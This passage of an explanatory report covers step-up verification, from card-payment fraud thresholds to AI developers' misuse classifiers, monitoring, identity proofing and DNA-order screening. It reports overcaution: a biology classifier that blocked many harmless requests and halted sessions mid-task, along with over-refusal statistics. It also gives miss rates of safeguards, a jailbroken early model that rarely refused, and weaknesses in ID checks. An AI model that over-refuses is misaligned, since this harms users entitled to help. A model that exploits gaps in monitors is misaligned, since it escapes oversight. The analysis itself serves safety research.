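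A later Javelin report, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), gave a lower estimate, with 6.7% of consumers affected by fraud-related false declines in 2017. The drop may reflect better screening or differences in what the surveys counted. Both figures rely on customers knowing why a payment failed, and both count people rather than payments. If every consumer made 200 card payments a year and 15% of consumers had one falsely declined, only 0.075% of payments would be affected.

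*Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?*, a community blog post on Finextra, gives a much higher figure. It cites a Worldpay blog for the claim that 11% of US online transactions are "falsely declined". A study by the trade publication PYMNTS and the payment company Nuvei, which surveyed 300 executives at online retailers with revenues above $100 million, also reports 11%, but as the average share of online payments that fail at US firms. The two figures may not have a common origin, but the failure rate is not a false-decline rate, because payments can fail for reasons other than suspected fraud.

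Evidence on the wider effects of false declines also comes from commercial sources. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) states that customers who have had more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Some of them might have stopped using the card anyway, for example because they had little money in the account. Visa also reports, from a 2026 survey of merchants, that false positives are rising while fraud falls. This is consistent with merchants becoming too strict, but merchants, like everyone else, have difficulty recognising false declines.

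### How many buyers fail a challenge?

Here companies can at least count what happens. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* draws on the anonymised records of clients of Ravelin, a fraud-detection company, from January to July 2025:

| | Payments on the frictionless path | Challenged buyers who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 62% | 75% |
| North America | 54% | 85% |
| Worldwide | 58% | 76% |

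Broadcom, whose Arcot network authenticates card payments for issuers, reports similar results from a different set of customers. Of 223.5 million transactions in February 2026, 58.4% went through without a challenge and 89.5% succeeded overall. If the remaining 41.6% were all challenged, about 75% of those challenges succeeded.

So roughly a quarter of challenges fail, well above the 10% abandonment in the worked example. But some of the people who fail are fraudsters. If 3% of challenged buyers are fraudsters and 90% of those fail, a 75% success rate means that about 23% of genuine buyers fail. Those buyers can try again or use another card, and if half of them do, the effective abandonment rate is near 12%. The lower threshold depends heavily on the share who return, which none of these companies publishes.

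Customers may be more likely to pass a check they are familiar with. Japan made authentication mandatory for online card payments in April 2025, and *The conversion paradox*, by the payment processor Stripe, reports that the number of payments through 3-D Secure quadrupled. About 60% took the frictionless path, and businesses had an average conversion rate of 93%. Stripe attributes the high success rate of challenges to Japanese cardholders' experience with one-time passwords and banking apps. Disputes fell by more than 30% from a year earlier, but Stripe had no comparison group without the mandate.

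French official data indicate that banks are good at picking out safer payments to exempt from strong authentication. According to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), domestic online payments that used an exemption within 3-D Secure had a fraud rate of 0.03%, against 0.06% for those with strong authentication.

They may, however, challenge too many of the rest. If 40% of fraudsters pass, a fraud rate of 0.06% after the challenge implies a rate of around 0.15% before it. Even if only 10% pass, the earlier rate would have been about 0.6%. Both figures are below the lower threshold in the worked example, so on cost alone a bank would have allowed many of these payments unchallenged. This calculation ignores deterrence, and fraud would probably rise if thieves knew they would face fewer challenges. Still, it suggests that the law leads banks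 to make many challenges that they would not make on cost alone. The UK government similarly found that strong authentication reduced fraud but created burdensome friction, and the law firm A&O Shearman reports that the government has committed to revoking the relevant provisions.

### Tuning the thresholds

Since a and q are uncertain, a bank can test a new threshold on a small share of traffic. Khadka and Das suggest estimating the cost of friction this way, by randomly giving some users a different challenge process and comparing how many drop out.

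Suppose the bank takes 20,000 payments, each with a 1.5% chance of fraud, challenges a random half and allows the rest. With the figures from the worked example, the challenged half would cost about €23,200 and the other half €30,000, so the challenge is worthwhile. But the bank would lose about 985 genuine sales from the challenged half immediately, while most of the fraud reports from the other half would arrive later. If it ended the trial after a week, it would probably conclude, wrongly, that the challenge was not worthwhile.

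Manapat, who worked on fraud detection at Stripe, gives an example of this delay's effect in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A company that trains a model at the end of December uses payments only up to October, to allow 60 days for disputes to arrive. The newest payments in its training data are therefore two months old when the model goes live.

The labels that do arrive contain errors. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement suspects that much of the reported fraud on merchant-initiated payments consists of commercial disputes, such as when a customer denies having taken out a subscription.

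The missing labels for declined payments do more damage. Manapat describes a company that retrains its model after a year of blocking suspicious payments and finds the new model much worse. The old model had blocked the most obvious fraud, so the new one had few examples of it to learn from. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour somewhat, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

Manapat's illustration shows how a random sample of suspicious payments can fill this gap. A company processes a million payments, of which 100,000 score above its blocking threshold. It lets through a random 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 are fraudulent, so the precision of its blocking rule is about 80%. Each sampled payment represents 20, so the company can estimate that 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, which gives a recall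 of 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. When the company retrains the model, it gives each sampled payment a weight of 20 because that payment represents 20.

Learning this would cost €800,000, at €200 for each of the 4,000 frauds. Manapat's improved version lets through more payments just above the threshold, where the company is least sure, and almost none with the highest scores. A payment that had a 20% chance of getting through then counts as five, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. The company can use these weights to estimate how a threshold of 62 would perform before moving to it from 50. A smaller sample allows less fraud but makes the estimates less certain, so the company has to decide how much fraud to accept for better estimates.

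Thresholds need regular updating because fraudsters look for them. Butler and colleagues describe fraudsters probing Amazon's system and then clustering just below the threshold at which it investigates orders. To counter this, their system gives more weight to labelled orders near that threshold when it updates its model, and it can gradually discount old patterns.

### How often risk-based login interrupts people

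Websites face the same trade-off when someone signs in. Researchers use the term "risk-based authentication" for step-up verification at login. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth noted in *Is This Really You?* (2020) that several large services used it but kept their procedures secret, leaving outside researchers little to study.

Later research on real logins suggests that ordinary users seldom notice the check. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) modelled several kinds of attacker, including targeted attackers who know the victim's usual location and device. For users with a history of 12 logins, a system could in most cases block almost 98% of targeted attackers without ever asking the typical legitimate user to re-authenticate. With the better scoring method, requests remained rare even when it blocked more than 99.4%. These results describe the median user, so they give little information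 about the minority who travel or change devices often.

*Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) examined a large online service whose users had logged in only 3.8 times on average. Requests to re-authenticate became less frequent as a user's history grew, and daily users faced significantly fewer than people who logged in less often. The burden therefore falls mostly on new and occasional users, because the service has little data on their normal behaviour.

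The form of the check affects how people respond to it. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020) describes an experiment in which 592 people recruited online confirmed a login through an emailed code or link. The links made people more anxious than the codes did at first encounter. An unexpected email asking someone to click a link looks a lot like phishing, so a genuine user may sensibly ignore it, but the site will record a failed challenge.

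## Signals that could trigger a check in an AI model

A bank's most useful signals help it tell whether the buyer is really the cardholder. An AI developer can use some of them, but a person who wants to misuse a model will often sign in to his own account on his own laptop, so the login looks normal. The developer therefore has to rely much more on what people ask for and how their requests fit together over time.

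### From one request to many accounts

From a single request, a safety classifier can learn to identify the subject and how practical the question is, but not why someone is asking. For example, it can learn to distinguish a question about how a vaccine produces immunity from a request for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus.

Developers also check the model's output, since a vague question can lead to a specific answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an additional check, used on two of the three models in that family, that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. If the patterns suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether it should continue. This gives an earlier warning about the content but no more information about the user's purpose.

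A whole conversation also shows the user's stated purpose, the order of the questions and the user's reaction to a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the broader conversation can. Intent is harder to judge in conversations about biology, because a student's questions also tend to move from general principles to practical details. Contradictions are more useful, for example when a user who claims to work in a hospital laboratory asks how to order materials without an institution. Even then, the user may be a hobbyist who did not want to admit it.

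An account builds up a history over several weeks. OpenAI may review an account more deeply, sometimes with a human reviewer, when it crosses a set threshold in the company's monitoring. The company looks for repeated attempts to get practical biological help that its policy forbids, among other things.

Repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than they seem. A virologist may set off the same flag ten times because she studies viruses, so the later flags add very little. Treating the ten flags as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. If the flag is three times as common among malicious users as among legitimate ones, that calculation would multiply the odds of misuse by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A change in behaviour can be more informative. If an account that has produced marketing copy for a year suddenly turns to detailed questions about one pathogen, it may have a new user,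 and authentication can check whether it does.

One person can divide a project among several accounts, so links between accounts matter. A shared payment card, a shared device or nearly identical wording can connect them, but colleagues in one laboratory may also share a card, a network and a research topic. Many people can also use one account, as did the dozen or so customers who reached Claude through the reseller. OpenAI lets businesses that build products on its models attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

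Device, payment and location data are most useful for detecting a stolen account or an attempt to get round regional restrictions. A stolen card is good evidence of dishonesty, but an unexpected location often means only that the user is travelling or uses a privacy service. None of this data shows what the user wants to do with an answer, and it does little to identify a malicious user with a genuine card and a settled address.

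The signals are more useful in combination. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so the same question can get a different response depending on the account. A step-up system could similarly require an identity check from a user with a worrying history for less risky requests than it would from other users.

### Building a safety classifier

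Most of these systems depend on a classifier that can recognise sensitive content. A developer builds one in roughly the following steps.

Building a classifier begins with written rules that separate restricted content from allowed content. Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's constitution. A rule such as "block dangerous virology" would be too vague to apply consistently, so the rules need to cover ordinary cases in detail, such as a patient who asks what a positive virus test means.

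The developer then uses the rules to produce training examples of restricted and allowed requests and outputs. The most useful are pairs of restricted and allowed examples that differ only slightly, because the classifier has to learn where the boundary lies. The trained classifier scores each new request or output by how likely it is to be restricted.

Next, the developer tests the classifier on examples it has not seen. The classifier may flag allowed content (a false positive) or miss restricted content (a false negative). The tests should also include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the safeguards.

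Finally, the developer chooses the score above which the system will act. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 benign biology requests, with these hypothetical results:

| Flag scores above | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2,000 |

A cut-off of 0.5 separates the two groups fairly well. But real attackers may write requests that differ from those in the test, and a jailbreak may lower a harmful request's score. The developer might therefore choose a cut-off of 0.1, which catches 40 more harmful requests but also flags 1,700 more benign ones. The range from 0.1 to 0.5 is a safety margin, in which the developer blocks content that is very probably harmless.

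A developer can reduce the number of benign requests in that band in three ways, which look the same to users. It can raise the cut-off, which lets more harmful requests through. It can rewrite the rules to allow content it used to restrict, which is safe only if the content is harmless. Or it can train a better classifier, which may reduce both kinds of error.

### Claude Fable 5's launch and retraining

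Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a very wide margin in biology. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic was concerned because, although it judged that the underlying model fell short of replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

One source of doubt was a benign exercise in which six teams designed a way to protect rice from a fungal disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

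Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, so it prioritized catching everything it wanted to restrict and left the classifier's precision for later. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That would have made users in other fields wait because of a problem in biology.

In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the system passed flagged requests to the newest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August) and told the user which model had answered. The Messages API, which software developers use to connect to the model directly, blocked flagged requests by default and returned a code for the category of refusal. Developers could write their own fallback or ask Anthropic to apply one automatically. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback was automatic and developers could not turn it off.

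The harm from a false positive therefore varied. Someone with a question about a blood test got an answer from a weaker model, which may have been just as good. A program not written to handle a refusal could fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained of harmless requests setting off the safeguards, and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

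In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could answer far more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks.

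Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so the model was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic now offers trusted access for this work through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

The 85% figure is the reduction in blocks, not the share of biology requests that still fall back. If 95% of biology requests fell back at launch, an 85% reduction would leave roughly 14% still falling back.

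The figure also does not give the rate of missed harmful requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no number. In the hypothetical table above, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 also reduces benign flags by 85%, from 2,000 to 300, but multiplies missed harmful requests by five. Anthropic retrained the classifier rather than just moving a cut-off, so its result is probably better than that, but the published figure alone is not enough to confirm this.

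The retraining probably made a flag a better reason to ask for proof. Suppose that at launch the classifier flagged 95% of biology requests from legitimate users and 99% from malicious ones. A flag would then have shown little more than that the request was about biology. If the share for legitimate users fell to 14% and the share for malicious users stayed at 99%, a flag would be about seven times as common among malicious requests as among legitimate ones. Even if the classifier now caught only 90% of malicious requests, a flag would still be more than six times as common among them. But the share of malicious requests it missed would have risen from 1% to 10%, which could be a serious loss if some of those requests came from capable attackers.

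### Blocking at once or reviewing later

A real-time system must decide before the user sees the answer, so it has to be fast and use little enough computing power to run on every conversation. OpenAI uses two tiers. A quick classifier checks only whether the content concerns one of the restricted fields. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about the safety rules, classifies the type of threat the response poses and blocks it if the risk is high. The slower model has to process only a small part of the traffic, but content that the classifier misses never reaches it.

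Later analysis can draw on weeks of activity, linked accounts and human judgement. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes combining automated detection with human reviewers. The company can suspend an account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Later analysis also disrupts legitimate users less, because they can keep working while someone reviews their account.

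The drawback is that AI developers cannot take back information. A bank that discovers fraud two weeks late loses a known sum and may recover part of it, whereas an AI developer that discovers misuse that late can close the account, but the user keeps every answer. When Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts, for example, it could not take back the grant application that Claude had already drafted.

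The harm from a delayed response depends on how the dangerous help is spread over time. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about missing a single harmful answer. Suppose a harmful project needs 40 answers over eight weeks, and a reviewer closes the account after two weeks. If the answers come at a steady pace and matter equally, the attacker has ten and must find the other 30 elsewhere. The ban achieves much less if the attacker got help with the hardest problem in the first week.

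A real-time signal lets the developer withhold an answer until the user passes a check, whereas a later review can affect only what happens next. That review can still lead to a check, since OpenAI may respond by adding monitoring, restricting the account more tightly or prompting the user to apply for a trusted access programme. The check has to come first if a single answer would be dangerous, but a developer cannot act on a pattern that takes weeks to emerge until it appears.

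### Published error rates

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of its real-time monitoring system on high-risk examples:

| Test examples, July 2026 | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Biology, overall | 94.8% |
| Biology, prompts | 87.7% |
| Biology, outputs | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity, overall | 80.6% |

OpenAI built the test from difficult material, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators found, and invented examples of behaviour it had not yet seen. The system might miss fewer than 5.2% of harmful biology requests in ordinary use because those requests may be easier to detect, but it might miss more if attackers adapt to it. OpenAI reports recall of 93.5% in a separate early test on prompts from testers who attempted tasks related to novel biological threats.

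The prompt and output checks seem to miss many of the same cases, if the overall figure counts an example as caught when either its prompt or its output is flagged. Checking both helps, but less than it would if the checks were independent, in which case miss rates of 12.3% and 10.3% would combine to only about 1.3%.

These figures leave out false positives, without which one cannot work out how many legitimate users the system would send to a check. OpenAI does publish both kinds of error for the model's own refusals, which it tests without the monitoring system:

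| Biology tests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe prompts | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe responses to dual-use prompts | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Benign prompts without an unnecessary refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% |

Unnecessary refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, while unsafe responses to severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI called this a slight safety regression alongside a meaningful reduction in over-refusal. A reader would need both rates to judge a change like the one Anthropic made to Fable 5.

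OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. If they failed independently, about 0.3% of severe prompts would get past both (5.7% × 5.2%). This estimate is probably too optimistic, since a disguised request may get past both, and the two rates come from different tests.

The layers matter because one can fail, as an outside test of a newer model shows. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. One of its benchmarks asks the model for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Every version with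 full production safeguards refused throughout. At least on this benchmark, the classifiers would therefore have made up for the early version's weakness, but the model's own refusals would rarely have backed them up.

Anthropic has published less that allows a comparison. It says the safeguards for Fable 5.1, a later version, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It also chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable in that area. A developer may therefore have to widen the margin with each stronger model, even as its classifiers improve.

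*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that Amodei thinks more capable models require. The company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers, according to the essay as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

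This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the training delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei's statement about the classifiers concerns misuse in general, so the weakness may lie more in cybersecurity than in biology. Still, in June Anthropic had released a model with an imprecise classifier and let it block too much. By November it was holding models back, which suggests that it no longer considered overblocking a sufficient safeguard.

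### Is biology too unpredictable for content signals?

One objection to using content signals in biology is that the function of a biological design is hard to predict. A security researcher can run suspicious code on an isolated computer and watch what it does, but a biologist has to make a new protein and test it in a laboratory to learn what it does. Small changes to a sequence can have large effects or none. Anthropic treats this kind of prediction as a test of frontier ability, and its system card describes an RNA modelling and design task with a comparison group of 57 leading experts in the field. A small, fast classifier is unlikely to predict a design's function when such experts find it difficult.

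The usual reply is that a signal only has to be strong enough to justify asking for more proof. In the payments example, the bank challenged buyers when the chance of fraud was above 1.1% but declined them only above 47%. A developer could likewise request an identity check based on a signal far too weak to justify a refusal. Refusing 1,000 legitimate users for each malicious one, as in the earlier example, would be hard to defend, but asking each of them to complete one two-minute check might be reasonable.

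The reply deals well with false positives, but false negatives are harder. A request that looks harmless because nobody can foresee what the result would do won't set off a check. A developer can reduce this problem by looking for subjects instead of effects. A classifier can often recognise that a user is modifying a viral protein even when it can't predict what the modified protein does. Fable 5's restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design work this way. They don't depend on predicting function, but they flag nearly everyone who works in those fields.

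That burden depends on what the flag leads to. A virologist who has to prove her identity once may hardly mind that the signal was crude. If the flag sends her to an application that takes weeks, it hinders her almost as much as a refusal, and the developer needs a much more accurate signal to justify it. Subject-based signals also need recognisable content. When an AI agent processes a data file that doesn't name an organism, the classifier may have little more than the bare sequence to work from, and the original objection applies again.

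## What each level of verification can and cannot establish

When a signal prompts an AI developer to ask a user for more proof, the developer has to decide which proof to ask for. The options range from a code sent to a phone up to a background check. Higher-level checks generally cost more and take longer, but each check establishes something different about the user, so someone who passes an expensive check could still fail a cheap one. The costs and delays below are rough and vary between countries.

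| Check | What it proves | How long the proof stays good | Typical cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed phone or payment card | The user controls this number or card | Until the number or card changes hands | A few cents; seconds |
| Identity document with live selfie | The user is probably the person named on the document | For years, if the login keeps other people out | A few dollars; minutes |
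| Hardware security key | The person logging in holds the registered key | Until the owner loses or lends it | $25 to $60; days if the user has to order one |
| Business registration | A company of this name legally exists | Until it closes or changes owners | Free or tens of dollars; minutes to days |
| Institutional reference | An institution confirms that this person works there | Until the person leaves | Staff time on both sides; days to weeks |
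| Review of a named project | Reviewers find the stated purpose credible | Until the project changes or ends | Hours of expert time; weeks |
| Background screening | A search found no disqualifying record | It describes one moment, so employers repeat it every few years | Tens to hundreds of dollars; days to months |

A confirmed phone number proves little about who someone is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies phone and bank accounts as "fair" evidence of identity, the weakest of three grades. Even that grade assumes the phone company or bank followed formal procedures to identify the customer. A code typed into a website shows only that the user can read messages sent to the number, and in some countries anyone can buy a prepaid number without giving a name. The check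 mainly slows down people who want many accounts.

A business registration check can confirm that a company is registered, but not that it is legitimate. In many countries anyone can register a company online within days, and the register does not show whether the company has a laboratory. The developer also has to confirm that the applicant is authorized to act for the company.

An institutional reference is better evidence because it comes from someone who knows the applicant, but only if the developer finds the institution's contact details itself. Otherwise the applicant could supply a friend's number. References also go out of date. If a developer renews them yearly and universities don't report departures, a researcher who leaves will keep her access for about six months on average.

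Project review is the only one of these checks that examines the purpose of the work. Reviewers can judge whether a plan makes sense, but they can't tell whether the applicant means to follow it. However, the developer can compare later activity with the approved plan and notice, for example, if a researcher with approval for diagnostic tests starts asking how to modify a virus.

Background screening covers past conduct, such as criminal convictions. In the United States, people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins need a security risk assessment from the FBI, and approval lasts at most three years.

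### Proof of identity and strength of login

NIST grades identity proofing and login separately. Its three identity assurance levels (IALs) measure confidence in who the person is:

| Level | What it requires | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Personal details that match reliable records, and some evidence that they belong to the applicant | Automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
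| IAL2 | More evidence, and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant | Basic forgeries, stolen documents, simple deception |
| IAL3 | A meeting on site with a trained agent, and a biometric such as a facial image | Advanced forgeries, theft and deception |

A document check with a live selfie is a typical part of IAL2, which applicants can complete remotely.

Three authenticator assurance levels (AALs) measure confidence that the same person has returned. AAL1 allows a password alone, and AAL2 requires two factors. AAL3 requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave the device that stores it, such as a security key. The cryptographic key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture anything useful.

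An organisation can use the levels in any combination. Maler, an identity consultant, gives the example of combining light proofing at IAL1 with a login at AAL3. NIST's *Change Log* says that an earlier revision separated the two scales partly to allow strong pseudonymous logins, in which a service knows that the same user has returned but not who the user is. One example is a security key on an account opened under a false name. By contrast, a passport check followed by a weak password verifies the user's identity but gives little protection against account theft.

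### How often document and face checks fail

A remote identity check has three technical steps. Software decides whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie matches the photograph on the document, and whether the selfie shows a live person instead of a mask or a picture. NIST limits the errors at each step:

| Step | Fraudulent attempts accepted | Genuine attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
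| Document | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Face match | At most 0.01% | At most 1% |
| Live person | Under 7% | No limit specified |

The limit for accepting forged documents is a thousand times looser than the limit for accepting the wrong face, and reflects what the technology could do. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* traces it to US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests of 12 document checkers, which led to a recommendation to choose systems with error rates below 10%.

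DHS tested seven more document checkers in 2025, using identity documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones supplied through a DHS laboratory. Only one met the department's minimum standards for both accepting genuine documents and rejecting fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another wrongly rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. The worst rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so it accepted fraudulent documents at more than three times the rate of genuine ones. AI developers have users all over the world, and a test using documents from two American states shows little about how these products would handle documents from other countries.

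Face matching works much better than detecting forged documents. Ten of 16 products met all the DHS minimum standards. However, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median product's error rate was 11 times higher for impostors who were demographically similar to the document's owner. At NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, an 11-fold increase would raise the rate to about one in 900, still far below the error rate for forged documents.

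Checks that a live person is present gave mixed results in testing. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes 12 systems that require no action from the user. Only one met the minimum standard for catching spoofs. That system accepted 1.7% of spoofs, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users and took 2.3 seconds. A system that required users to act took 23 seconds on average, accepted 3.3% of spoofs and rejected 4.8% of real users.

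A fraudster does not necessarily have to defeat all three steps. If a forged document carries his own photograph, his live face will match it, and only the document check stands in his way. A genuine applicant, however, has to pass every step. With false rejections of 10% for documents, 1% for face matching and 5% for the live-person test, which is the DHS threshold, the share of genuine applicants who pass is:

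0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.85

About 15% would fail if the errors were independent, which is close to what researchers found when they tested complete products. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,991 people, recruited with the US General Services Administration, who photographed their identity cards and themselves with their own phones. The products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them.

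Some products also treated demographic groups differently. One falsely rejected 15.8% of participants on average, but more than 21.3% of Black participants and a similarly high share of people with darker skin, which was outside the range the researchers expected from chance. Another rejected unusually few Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The product with the lowest overall false rejection rate showed no significant difference by age, gender, race or skin tone, so a product can be accurate without treating groups unequally. NIST now requires that face matching perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population.

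An AI developer's rejection rates could be lower or higher than these. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a blurred photograph as a real applicant would. But the results leave out people who gave up partway, some of them for technical reasons. NIST recommends that services offer a trained referee to help people the automated process can't handle, such as those without the usual documents.

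These error rates do not capture all the risk from synthetic media, because the live-person tests only measure spoofs presented to a camera. In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds a forged video into the connection between the camera and the company's software. Temoshok and colleagues warn in their guidelines that all remote identity proofing is vulnerable to this in some way, including video interviews with trained staff. Detecting spoofs and requiring live capture make such attacks harder, but they consider these measures insufficient on their own.

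NIST requires identity services to test their forgery detectors against available fakes and to disclose the miss rates to client organisations on request. An AI developer could use these rates to compare products before buying one, though a detector that performs well against existing fakes may do worse as generators improve. IAL3 requires the applicant and the document to be physically present, which prevents video injection but is impractical for a casual user with one biology question.

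### Identity and intent

Even a perfect identity check would not reveal why someone wants access. NIST's guidelines do not cover how to decide whether a person is suitable for a service. A malicious user with a genuine passport is about as likely to pass as anyone else, so a pass alone does not lower the odds of misuse.

Background checks also cannot rule out later misuse. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had passed the laboratory's security screening. He died before any trial, and a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the source of the anthrax.

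An identity check can still reduce the share of malicious users among those who pass by deterring some of them from trying. Suppose half of malicious users give up when a developer asks for a passport, while all legitimate users continue. The malicious share among those who pass then falls by about half. The effect probably varies a great deal between attackers. Someone who fears prison has a strong reason to stop, but someone who expects to die in the attack does not, and a state may protect scientists who work for it from prosecution.

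Identity proofing also helps a developer keep out people it has already banned, who may otherwise need only a new email address to return. The developer can compare each new applicant's face with those of banned users, even if the name is different. NIST allows one false alarm per 1,000 searches of this kind. At that rate, if 100,000 people applied, 20 of whom were banned users, a search that found all 20 would also flag about 100 people who had not been banned. NIST therefore requires a person to review a match before the service rejects anyone because of it. The developer must also store the faces of banned users, which reduces those users' privacy.

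A verified name can help investigators find a suspect's AI account. Police who discover a suspicious home laboratory could ask AI developers whether its owner had an account, and the conversations might show what he was trying to make and how far he had got. An account under an invented name would be much harder to find. But verification helps in this way only after somebody has noticed a threat, which may be too late to prevent harm.

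### Customer checks on DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA have long checked both their customers and what those customers order, which makes them the nearest working precedent for a legitimacy check in biology. A researcher sends a sequence as text, and the company makes and ships the molecule. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first private efforts to prevent misuse to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) recounts that the industry's consortium and the US health department recommended checks on both sequences and customers in 2009 and 2010.

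The usual process resembles step-up verification. The supplier compares each order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders don't match, so they go ahead. If an order matches, the supplier asks who will use the DNA and for what, and confirms the customer's institution. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities. The 2024 US framework followed this pattern, requiring suppliers to verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered sequences of concern (summarized in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

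The customer is often not the final user, so federal guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records when one user passes it to another. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security similarly advises makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to check both the buyer and the institution. The institution should also agree to keep unauthorised users away from the machine. An AI developer that sells access to a university has much the same problem, since it may know the university but not which person is using the model.

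DNA suppliers have one advantage because their customers already expect to wait. EBRC reports that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length fragments in about a week, so a two-day check on a gene order may not delay the research much. Users of an AI model expect an answer in seconds, so they would notice the same check far more.

Evidence on how well suppliers carry out the checks is limited and not very reassuring. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The test covered sequence and customer screening together, because a supplier that failed to recognise a fragment had little reason to question the buyer. It therefore doesn't show how often suppliers would accept a suspicious customer after flagging a sequence.

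Publishing more detailed results could help attackers find the weakest supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that disclosures should leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The post's goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

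### The rules that now bind DNA suppliers

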